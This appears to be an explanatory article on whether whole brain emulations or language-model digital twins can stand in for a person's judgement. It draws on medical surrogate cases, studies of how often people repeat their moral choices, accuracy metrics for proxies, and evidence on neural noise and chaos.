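# Brain Emulations and Predictive Models as Proxies for Human Judgement

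## Two kinds of proxy for a person's judgement

A proxy for a person's judgement is a system whose answer others use in place of the answer the person would have given. One kind, a brain emulation, is a program that reproduces the processes of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. The other, a predictive model, forecasts a person's answers from records of what the person has said and done, without modelling the brain. Nobody has yet built an emulation of a human brain, but crude predictive models of individuals are easy to make today.

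A case from medical ethics shows why someone might want either kind of proxy. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops, leaving her brain badly injured by lack of oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no written instructions, and her husband and parents disagree strongly about what she would have wanted. In cultures that highly value individual choice, ethicists usually tell whoever decides for a patient like S to use substituted judgement, which means choosing as she would if she were able to. Earp and colleagues suggest that the family and doctors could consult a language model trained on S's writing. In a more speculative version of the case, they could ask a running copy of her brain.

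In both versions, S is the original, the person whose judgement matters, and the program is the proxy. The two programs are made in very different ways.

### Copying the brain

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the basic idea as scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the brain did. People informally call this "uploading", and often call the resulting program an upload. The word "emulation" comes from computing. A laptop can run a forty-year-old console's games because a program on it imitates the old chip's operations one by one. A simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, by contrast, mimics only the outward results.

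They also put the difference in symbols. Suppose a brain is in some state x at each moment, a rule f turns that state and the incoming signals I into the next state, and a rule g turns the state into behaviour O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its update rule is the same as the brain's, f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Its outputs then match the brain's because its inner workings do. Modellers define f at a chosen level of detail, such as neurons and the connections between them, rather than for every atom.

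Hospital scanners cannot pick out single neurons, so brain emulation requires a much more drastic kind of scanning. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe the stages in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. While the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of as many neurons as they can. After its death they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, to produce a wiring diagram called the connectome. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and synapses and tune them until the model's activity matches the recordings. Finally they connect the model to a simulated or robotic body, so that it has something to perceive and act on. The model also has to change over time as a brain does, which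 matters a good deal if it is meant to think for years.

This method destroys the brain. Scanning S before her cardiac arrest would have killed her, and scanning her after it would copy the injury. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss non-destructive scanning in an appendix. The method is also a very long way from working on people. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

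On Sandberg and Bostrom's account, the builders of an emulation would need a list of the brain's parts, the connections between them, and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. The emulation would then reproduce S's way of deciding, even if nobody understood it. Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of success distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which behaves like a human being, from an "individual" one, which keeps most of one person's memories and skills and whose activity resembles that person's brain more than any other. S's family would need at least an individual emulation. At a more demanding level, the emulation passes a personalised Turing test, meaning that people who know the original well cannot tell whether replies come from the original or the copy. They list separately whether the emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person, and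 leave both questions unexamined.

### Fitting the answers

The makers of a predictive model start instead from the person's behaviour. They collect situations the person has faced, along with what the person said or did in each, and adjust a program until it gives the same responses. In the notation above, they have a record of I and O but never observe x or f.

When the program is supposed to act on its predictions, engineers call the method imitation learning. The program trains on observed situations, each paired with a human's response, and learns to output that response. For example, a driving program can learn from recordings to turn the wheel where a human driver turned it.

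Current models of individuals mostly rest on a language model. This is a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, which its developers have tuned on an enormous body of text so that it predicts what comes next in a passage. Because questions and answers are also passages of text, the program can answer questions. Left as it is, it draws on the writing of a great many people. To aim it at one person, developers can put that person's past answers in front of it along with the new question, or they can fine-tune it, which means a further round of training on a smaller and more specific collection of text. The result is a digital twin, a predictive model of one named individual. For S the collection might include health records, answers to medical questionnaires, emails, blog posts, even her browsing and purchase histories. (An older proposal would have predicted her wishes from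 a survey of other people, using her age, gender and insurance status.)

Zanichelli and colleagues use a language model trained on a person's diary to show how the two designs differ. The model may convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions on subjects the diary covers. They expect that, if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, the model would most likely make up something plausible, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

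The boundary between the two kinds of proxy can blur, at least in theory. In *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor imagined giving an AI a long string of data that a human had produced and asking for the program most likely to have generated it. The contributor expected something "functionally similar to an upload". That program would be a predictive model, because it would be inferred from the person's data and not from a scan of their brain, but it might still do much of what the brain does. The distinction therefore concerns whether the builders get their information from brain tissue or from a record of what the person produced, and it does not determine how good either kind of proxy could be.

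### Who wants a proxy, and why

Part of the interest came from people worried about what to tell a very powerful AI to do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer, and were closer to the people they wished to be. The AI would need knowledge of actual people to work that out, and he mentioned both kinds of proxy as forms this knowledge might take: a complete readout of a person's brain state, or an approximate model of their mind.

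Sandberg and Bostrom had other motives for their 2008 roadmap. They wanted emulation as a test bed for neuroscience and theories of mind. They also thought copyable brains could have an immense effect on the economy, and that individuals might want back-up copies of themselves. The Oxford workshop behind the roadmap deliberately avoided ethics and personal identity.

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) combines the two lines of thought by defining an AI's goal as whatever a mathematically specified person would settle on after a very long time to think. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* explains it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano did not regard his version as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

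*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a personal blog post, compares a goal built on a computation that nobody could carry out to the phrase "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)", which picks out exactly one number even though nobody could compute it. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a LessWrong thread about Christiano's idea, one participant pointed out that the AI need not run the imagined person and could instead reason about the likely conclusion. Another replied that in practice the AI might have to run the computation, and might consume a ruinous amount of resources doing so. The opening post of *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* complained that anyone with the hardware and neuroscience to emulate a human brain would most likely have non-human AI already, so researchers should work on human values directly and stop daydreaming about uploads who would do it for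 them.

In medicine, relatives who have to decide for a patient often guess wrong about what the patient would want, and many find the responsibility distressing. A digital twin might help with both problems. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* reported in October 2025 that Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a researcher based at a public hospital in Seattle, was taking first steps towards a pilot of such "AI surrogates". The experts who spoke to Ars Technica said no hospital had deployed one yet.

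The same tools have a more modest use in survey research. If a model can predict a person's answers to new questions from their earlier answers, it could fill in for respondents who are expensive to reach or have dropped out. Earp and colleagues cite 2023 work by Kim and Lee on predicting such answers.

### What the person would say, and what is right

These users do not all want the same thing from a proxy, and discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish three questions: what the person would say if asked today, what the person would say after thinking for a very long time, and what the right answer is.

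An example from Yudkowsky shows the difference between the first two. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A model that predicted "A" would have predicted Fred's decision correctly. Yet in an obvious sense he wants box B, and he would say so at once if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition.

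Fred's example is easy because a single fact is enough to correct him. Voting on an unfamiliar law is harder. Suppose a region holds a referendum on a charge for pumping groundwater, and a voter, Ana, first learns of it from the summary on the ballot paper. She sees that her water bill would go up and votes no. With a year to read the hydrologists' reports and talk to neighbours whose wells have run dry, she would have voted yes. The law might still be bad. Perhaps the charge falls hardest on tenants in old buildings, who can do nothing about their pipes, and Ana, who has owned her house all her adult life, would never give this much weight however long she thought. In that case no was the better vote, though her reason for it had nothing to do with tenants. A proxy could predict Ana's vote on polling day perfectly and be useless as a guide to how she would vote after a year of study. Even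 a proxy that predicted both votes correctly would not show whether the law is good.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes the same point about Christiano's imagined thinker: at best, a model of someone's brain could accurately predict the ethical positions that person would come to hold, and it is a further step to say that those positions are correct. Some philosophers would object to calling this a further step. They think an answer is right because people would reach it under good enough conditions, and the difficulty is then to say which conditions are good enough.

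A pollster wants to predict Ana's hasty no, including any mistakes behind it, because that is how she will vote. Someone defining an AI's goals wants the conclusion she would reach after long reflection, usually hoping it will be closer to what is right. Doctors and relatives fall somewhere in between. They want to know what S would choose if she could, but she may never have thought about artificial feeding, and her first reaction might differ from what she would say after a week of discussion. What is best for her may differ from both. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the worry that a patient preference predictor would make it harder for clinicians and family to turn to what they believe is in the patient's best interests.

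The more a person reflects on a question, the further their answer moves from the one they would give today. Extended deliberation means thinking about a question for much longer, or with far greater resources, than the original person ever has. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what he would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer. Different ways of teaching him would probably lead to different answers, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of the men he might become.

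A proxy has drifted when its judgements move away from those its original holds or would reach. Changes of mind that the original would accept as improvements are endorsed changes instead. Fred's switch to box B is clearly endorsed. Yudkowsky grades the harder cases by "distance". At short distance, Fred would readily agree with the later view once someone explained it. At medium distance, he would agree only after long education and argument, but would then find it obvious in retrospect. At long distance, the present Fred finds the later view incomprehensible, so it is useless to ask him whether he endorses it.

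## What it takes for a proxy to reach the same decision

People sometimes give different answers to the same question on different days, even when they have learned nothing relevant in between. This makes it hard to say whether a proxy has reached the same decision as the person it represents. If someone says yes on Monday and no on Thursday, a proxy that says no matches only the Thursday answer.

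One approach is to treat a decision as a draw from a distribution. If someone were asked the same yes-or-no question on many ordinary days, with their memory of it wiped each time, they would say yes on some fraction of the days, p, and no on the rest. Someone with a settled view has a p close to 0 or 1, while someone who is badly torn has a p close to 0.5. Their answer on any one day is a single draw. Nobody can wipe a living person's memory this way, so researchers ask again after some days or months and hope that the results aren't too distorted by people remembering the question or by real changes in their views, either of which may happen.

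The value of p also depends on what counts as the same question. If rewording a question changes people's answers, each wording has its own distribution of answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested the same people for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

A proxy could match its original in three ways. The simplest is to give the same answer on one occasion, as when Ana votes no on the groundwater charge and the proxy also says no. Another is to have the same distribution of answers. If Ana would vote no on 80% of days, the proxy should say no 80% of the time, though the two may differ on any given day. The last is to answer for the same reasons, giving the same weight to the same considerations. Suppose Ana votes no because her bill would go up, and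 the proxy predicts no because most people her age vote that way. The proxy would be right about this ballot, but if the government offered homeowners a rebate, Ana might switch and the proxy wouldn't.

### How often people repeat themselves

Retest consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, came close to the imagined experiment. In each session, their participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, a short profile gave each patient's expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and level of obesity. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks,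 so one person could answer the same question as many as twenty times. The researchers swapped the patients' places and shuffled the order of the facts to make people less likely to recognise a pair.

They then worked out each person's response stability, which is the share of those answers that went to the patient the person chose more often, so it can't fall below 50%. Among the 52 people who answered enough questions, it averaged at least 99% on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88% on three pairs that divided people. Some individuals were at 50% on a divisive pair, meaning they chose each patient equally often. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

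Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. People had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. On the divisive pairs, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person put on each fact, and found that choices were less stable when those weights made the two patients nearly equal.

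Response stability differs from retest consistency. Someone who picks patient A 86% of the time and patient B otherwise will give the same answer twice with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%, if the two answers are independent.

People waver similarly on moral questions about life and death. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then repeated them six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. People rated each act on a scale from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). The correlation between a person's first and second ratings averaged 0.66. Of the ratings, 49% changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, moving about three and a half points on average. Slightly more than half of the participants crossed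 the midpoint on at least one dilemma.

Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's answers to dilemmas of this sort were roughly as stable as their answers to two general questionnaires about morality, which suggests that people aren't less steady just because the dilemmas are odd.

If these people changed their minds for good reasons, a proxy ought to follow them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of them back for a third round to find out whether they had. A considered change should last, but people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing again. Those who reported changing their mind after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for only about a sixth of the changed ratings. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that some of the remaining changes may come from the survey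 itself, since participants may take a hypothetical question less seriously than a real choice.

Professionals can also be inconsistent in their own field. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) discusses judgements that should agree but don't, including those of a doctor or judge who decides differently in the morning and in the afternoon. In Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book, also titled *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein call this variation within one person "occasion noise". The book's examples include fingerprint examiners, according to *How noisy is your company*, a review in strategy+business.

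*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) retested 72 examiners on 25 pairs of prints each that they had judged about seven months before, without telling them they had seen the pairs already. Examiners could decide that the two prints came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that the evidence was inconclusive. They repeated 89.1% of their "same finger" decisions and 90.1% of their "different finger" decisions. On pairs they had rated difficult, both figures fell to about 70%. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive" rather than to the opposite verdict.

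Most of this inconsistency appeared within days. Examiners first had to decide whether a crime-scene print was good enough to identify anyone. When they judged the same print again, they made the same decision 92.2% of the time within days and 89.7% after seven months.

### Steady answers, shifting reasons

A person can also repeat an answer without having the same reasons for it. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for this in a larger kidney study, in which 404 people each completed at least three sessions and saw eight facts about every patient. People departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. For each session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the person's choices to estimate how heavily the person weighed each fact. They then compared the predictions of models from different sessions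 on 10,000 randomly generated pairs.

They split the participants at the median on both measures, the stability of the answers and the stability of the fitted models. Most people fell in the same half on both. But 49 gave relatively stable answers to the repeated pairs while the weights behind their choices seemed to shift, and another 55 had relatively stable weights but less stable answers. A proxy built for one of the 49 after the first session might have kept matching her answers to the repeated pairs even though its weights no longer reflected her reasons for them.

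These weights are estimated from 60 choices, so some of the apparent shifting comes from the fitting. Boerstler and colleagues checked for this in their own study by fitting models to the choices of a fixed rule. Models from different sessions agreed on about 89% of all possible pairs for the rule, compared with 80 to 83% for real people. People do seem to change how they weigh things, but the fixed rule still produced more than half as much disagreement as people did.

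Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't reveal why someone changed. To test whether a proxy shares a person's reasons, researchers would need the person's explanations as well. They could also alter one consideration at a time, as with Ana's rebate, and see whether the person and the proxy both respond.

### Scoring a proxy against someone who wavers

Tests of digital twins usually compare one answer from the person with one answer from the twin. For answers on a scale, a common measure is

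accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation / range)

The mean absolute deviation is the average size of the gap between the person's answers and the twin's, and the range is the distance from one end of the scale to the other. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and a twin that answers 6. The gap is 1 and the range is 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the same formula gives the share of answers that match.

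High scores on this measure are easy to get. A proxy that always answers 4 on the 1-to-7 scale is at most three points off, so it always scores at least 0.5. If people's answers are spread evenly over the scale, it averages 0.71. Random answers scored 0.629 on the questions that Peng and colleagues used, so a digital twin's reported accuracy of 75% should be compared with a baseline like that.

Some researchers divide a proxy's accuracy by retest consistency, because a proxy shouldn't be expected to predict a person better than the person's own earlier answer does. A proxy that does equally well then scores 1. This seems reasonable, but a proxy can score close to 1 without any information about individuals. Suppose 80% of people say yes to a question, and people repeat their own answer 85% of the time. A proxy that predicts yes for everybody has an accuracy of 0.80 and a score of 0.80/0.85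 = 0.94, which would probably lead a reader to think the proxy was well informed about these people.

Correlation across people is a better test of that. For a single question, it measures whether people who gave higher answers have proxies that also gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of answers fall on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. The proxy that always answers yes gives the same answer for everyone, so its answers can't correlate with theirs.

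Even an exact copy of each person would fall well short of 1 in this example. Two people picked at random would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a person and an exact copy answering independently would agree 85% of the time. For yes-or-no answers with the same overall share of yeses on both sides, the correlation is the fraction of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement:

(0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

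A low correlation therefore means little until one knows how well people correlate with themselves.

Correlation across questions is usually a much easier test. For each person, researchers check whether the proxy's answers rise and fall with that person's answers from question to question. There are some statements that nearly everybody agrees with and others that nearly everybody rejects, so a proxy that reproduces this pattern can do well for each person without being able to tell them apart. Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier study of digital twins reported this kind of correlation, with a much higher figure than theirs.

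Dividing by retest consistency can also give a crude proxy a higher score than an exact copy of the person. If a person says yes with probability 0.8, and an exact copy answers independently with the same probability, both say yes 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both say no 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. The person's retest consistency is also 68%, so the copy scores 0.68 / 0.68 = 1.00. A crude proxy that always says yes agrees with the person 80% of the time, so it scores 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18. The same thing happens with anyone who leans towards one answer without being certain.

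Whether this is a fault depends on what the proxy is for. If doctors have to make one decision for S, the patient in a persistent vegetative state, her most frequent answer may be a better guide than a single draw that could have come from a bad day. But a proxy that always gives that answer hides that she was torn, which her family might want to know. It also fails badly for groups. A pollster who replaced 1,000 voters like this with proxies that always say yes would forecast 1,000 yes votes, when only about 800 of the voters would vote yes.

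A fairer test for wavering people is to ask the proxy for a probability and score the squared difference between that probability and the person's answer, again counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If the person says yes 80% of the time, a proxy that forecasts 1 has an average squared error of 0.20. A proxy that forecasts 0.8 has an average squared error of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, the lowest possible. The operators of an exact copy could find the right probability by running the copy many times and counting the yeses.

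### Rare cases and errors that all point one way

A proxy can also be accurate on average and still fail on the few decisions that matter most. One that gets 990 routine decisions right and ten important ones wrong is 99% accurate, but people would not want it to make the important ones.

A proxy can be less accurate for people with unusual traits. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave language models a person's social media posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The models did better with people who had middling scores on a trait than with people who had low or high scores. With people at the extremes, they often stayed close to central values, or did well at one end of a trait and badly at the other. A proxy that guesses the typical answer is least useful to someone whose views are unusual, and there may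 be too few such people to affect the average error much.

Ruling out rare failures takes a lot of testing. If a proxy passes n independent tests without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, all on cases like the ones that matter. That estimate is optimistic when the original is a human, because a disagreement doesn't always mean the proxy has failed. If a person disagrees with herself 15% of the time, a flaw that affects one case in 100 will be very hard to spot.

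The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose two proxies each depart from their original's usual choice in 100 of 1,000 kidney decisions between a parent and someone without children. The first wrongly favours the parent 50 times and the other patient 50 times, while the second wrongly passes over the parent all 100 times. Both are 90% accurate, but the first proxy's errors cancel out, whereas the second gives parents 100 fewer kidneys than its original's usual choices would. Correlation can also miss this kind of error, because a proxy that rates everything two points too high can still correlate perfectly with the people it stands for. Peng and colleagues therefore also compared the twins' average answer with the humans', and they list ideological bias among the ways twins distort what people think.

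Asking again helps with errors that come from occasion noise. In the fingerprint study, Ulery and colleagues retested 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly decided that two prints came from different fingers. The same examiner repeated the mistake only 30% of the time, and they estimated that a different examiner would have made it 19% of the time. None of the four wrong "same finger" decisions was repeated, though four is a very small number. A proxy that leans consistently in one direction would mostly repeat its mistakes if asked again, and so would a vote among a thousand copies of it.

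## Whether a full brain emulation would decide as its original does

A brain emulation ought to be the best proxy anyone could build, because it would reach its answers by the same steps as the person. It should therefore share the person's reasons and waver over the same questions. The argument that it would decide as its original does has four premises:

1. What a person decides depends on the state of their brain and on the input the brain receives.
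2. A computer can calculate the processes that lead from that state and input to the decision.
3. There is some level of detail below which differences have no effect on behaviour.
4. A scan can capture everything that matters at that level.

If all four are true, a program built from a good enough scan would make the same decision as the person when given the same input. Most of the serious doubts are about the level of detail and the scan.

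### From brain state to decision

Strokes, drugs, tumours and electrodes can change what people choose. *A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) cites work in which electrical stimulation of the brain gave people a desire to act. Someone who believes that an immaterial soul also influences decisions could still reject the premise that decisions depend only on the brain and its input. Sandberg and Bostrom consider physicalism, the view that everything about the mind depends on physical facts, convenient but not necessary for emulation. They think an emulation could pass for a particular person among people who know them well, whichever metaphysical view is right.

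The case for computability rests on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can calculate anything that a physical system can. Sandberg and Bostrom make a slightly weaker assumption, that brain activity is computable or that any uncomputable part has no relevant effect on behaviour. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees, arguing that mathematicians can recognise truths that no fixed program could prove, so the physics of the brain must include something uncomputable. Few neuroscientists agree with him. Even if he is wrong, a computable process may be far too slow to run on any real machine.

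A proxy does not have to be conscious to decide as its original does, at least if the four premises are true. A program that follows the brain's rules will make the same choices whether or not it feels anything. Feelings may affect choices, as when people avoid something because it hurts. If pain affects choices through brain activity, the emulation will include that activity. If pain affects choices in some way that no computation can reproduce, the computability premise is false, and the emulation's choices should differ from the original's in ways that testers could notice. Matching choices would not, however, prove that an emulation was conscious.

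### How much detail is enough

Neurons signal mainly by brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels to junctions called synapses, where it makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. A model can represent these events at different levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels, adapted from a list by the neuroscientist John Fiala. Each level from 5 to 11 adds to the one before it.

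| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in general terms, as in early AI programs |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spikes of individual neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in the parts of each cell |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
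| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | How proteins combine into larger complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes lie within the cell |
| 10 | Random behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Emulation at the more detailed levels takes vast amounts of simple data and computing power. The coarser levels need less of both, but modellers have to understand much more about what the parts do. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants thought that emulation would require something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that builders might need level 8 or 9, at least at first. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, and that level 6 or something more detailed was probably necessary.

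All of these guesses assume what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that events on a small scale affect the larger scale only in ways that a simple summary can capture. For example, an engineer can predict what a computer chip will calculate from its zeros and ones, without following any electrons. Turbulent water lacks scale separation, because small eddies keep changing the large ones and there is no scale below which a modeller can safely ignore the details. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if the brain also lacks scale separation, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

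Neuroscientists are still finding out which details matter. Revah, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding performance of cortical neurons*, found that how accurately a population of neurons encodes information depends on the number of cells, their size and how long fluctuations in the background noise last. Many large simulations treat each neuron as a single point with no size.

What builders count as success also matters. Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria start with a list of parts and a complete scan, then require a model that produces basic brain activity such as sleep and waking, and finally cover generic and individual emulations. Even the criterion for an individual emulation is a fairly weak test for a proxy, because a copy of S could be more like her than like anyone else alive and still give a different answer about artificial feeding.

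### What one extra spike does

Tiny disturbances in a brain can have visible effects. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* cites an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which rodents could detect when experimenters made a single neuron fire a rapid burst of spikes. The neuron was in the barrel cortex, which handles touch from the whiskers.

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, studied what a single spike does in the same region. They injected small pulses of current into neurons in anaesthetised rats and measured how much each pulse raised the chance of an extra spike. Combining this with the size of a typical signal at a synapse, they estimated that one incoming spike raises the receiving neuron's chance of firing by about 0.019. A neuron there connects to roughly 1,500 others,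 so one extra spike causes about

0.019 × 1,500 ≈ 28

further spikes. The uncertainty is large, at plus or minus 13, but a disturbance grows whenever each extra spike causes more than one other on average. Each of the 28 can set off another 28, and after five rounds there would be 28⁵, or about 17 million.

The network never produces that many extra spikes, because some of the spikes come from inhibitory neurons, which make other cells less likely to fire. These spikes partly cancel the effect of the rest, and the disturbance levels off once it removes spikes as often as it adds them. But by then the pattern of activity may be completely different from what it would have been without the disturbance.

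London and colleagues also checked their estimate directly by triggering one spike in one neuron and recording the cells around it. From the first experiment, they expected neighbouring cells to briefly fire an extra 0.04 to 0.08 times per second, and they observed an increase of 0.03 to 0.065. They doubted that anaesthesia had much effect on the figure of 28, since neurons in this region respond similarly in awake animals.

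Cortex is noisier under some conditions than others. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from layer 4 neurons in mice that were actively feeling objects with their whiskers. The neurons' responses to touch varied less than random firing would predict, and often varied as little as is theoretically possible.

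Researchers can run the same moment twice in a simulation, which is impossible with a living brain. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, did this with a model of a typical patch of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons. The model included random events at the synapses, where in a living brain an arriving spike may release its chemical signal as little as 10% of the time. They saved the model's complete state and restarted it twice, changing only the random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the gap between the two runs was more than half the gap between unrelated runs. When they gave both runs the same random numbers but added one spike to one of them, the runs still diverged, though more slowly. Runs also diverged when the only difference was a current that moved most spikes by less than a twentieth of a millisecond.

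Systems like the brain are chaotic, meaning that small differences grow until two runs have little in common. No scan could be accurate enough to prevent this divergence. Even a perfect copy would soon differ from its original in its individual neural spikes.

### Matching the odds

Defenders of emulation can answer that the original brain would also behave differently if it could be rewound and run again. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that an emulation behave within the range expected of the original if it had experienced the same noise. They suggest that a model might be good enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. For decisions, this amounts to asking for the same distribution of answers, which is the most one can ask when a person may answer the same question differently at different times.

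The experiments on single spikes give this reply some support. An extra spike changes everything that follows, and the network quickly loses any trace of which spike it was. London and colleagues therefore concluded that the cortex probably does not store information in exact patterns of spikes, and more likely relies on average firing rates across large populations of neurons. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a simulated network that fits this view. A large increase in noise made its activity look very different but only modestly increased the errors in the answers it computed. In Nolte and colleagues' model, sensory signals briefly overcame the chaos and made neurons fire at reliable times.

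The emulation's noise still has to be the right size, however. Suppose someone says yes when the reasons in favour, plus some random noise, add up to more than zero. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the net strength of the reasons is d, then

probability of yes = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With d equal to 0.84σ, the person says yes 80% of the time. An emulation with twice as much noise would say yes only 66% of the time. More worryingly, the same fault affects settled convictions. With d equal to 3σ, the original says no about once in 740 occasions, while the noisy emulation says no about once in 15. Steady errors matter too. If some flaw in the model always pushes against yes with a strength of 0.3σ, the original's 80% becomes 71%.

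Common simplifications can change the amount of noise in a simulated brain network. Webb, Rolls and colleagues (2011), in *Noise in Attractor Networks in the Brain*, compared two versions of a simulated decision-making network. In one, neurons had a graded range of firing rates, as they often do in the cortex, while in the other each neuron's rate took one of two values, as modellers usually assume. The graded version was noisier, so a modeller who chose the simpler one would have given the network too little noise.

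### Aaronson's objection

An emulation can match the probabilities of its original's choices only if those choices have definite probabilities. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that some human choices may not have them. A gambler can't predict a die roll but knows the probability of each result. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when nobody can give even the probabilities, and Aaronson asks whether human behaviour could be uncertain in this way for physical reasons.

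Aaronson's argument begins with the no-cloning theorem, a result in quantum physics that no procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Ordinary quantum randomness would not be enough for his argument, because physicists can calculate the odds that an atom will decay, and a copy of a brain could use a random number generator with the same odds. He therefore imagines "freebits", particles whose quantum states go back to the beginning of the universe, with no earlier event from which anyone could have learned those states or their probabilities. If a freebit affected whether a channel in a neuron's membrane opened, the neuron might fire when it otherwise wouldn't, and that difference might grow chaotically, in the way London and colleagues measured, until it changed a choice. A scan could not read the freebits without disturbing them, and if it ignored them, it would leave out something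 that affects what the person does. Aaronson offers this as a speculation that future evidence could refute.

The common objection that the brain is too warm and wet for delicate quantum states to last counts against theories in which the brain is a quantum computer, but Aaronson needs only an occasional tiny event whose effects grow. Ordinary molecular noise is a bigger problem for him. The brain contains an enormous amount of it, and freebits would have to be common and influential enough to make a difference on top of it. Nobody has evidence that they are. Nolte and colleagues used ordinary probabilities for the random events in their model, and could set them to reproduce the variability that experimenters had measured. If the brain's microscopic events always behave like noise with stable odds, a copy can replace them with random draws. It then doesn't need quantum-level detail, so the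 limits on scanning that detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom also mention as a possible obstacle, don't matter.

Aaronson discusses another objection. Suppose a computer program is connected to a box containing a gerbil, whose unpredictable movements settle some of the program's choices. The program becomes harder to predict, but it doesn't seem to gain anything worth calling free will. Aaronson replies that one can disconnect the gerbil and still have the whole program, whereas a brain may have no clear boundary between the unpredictable part and the rest.

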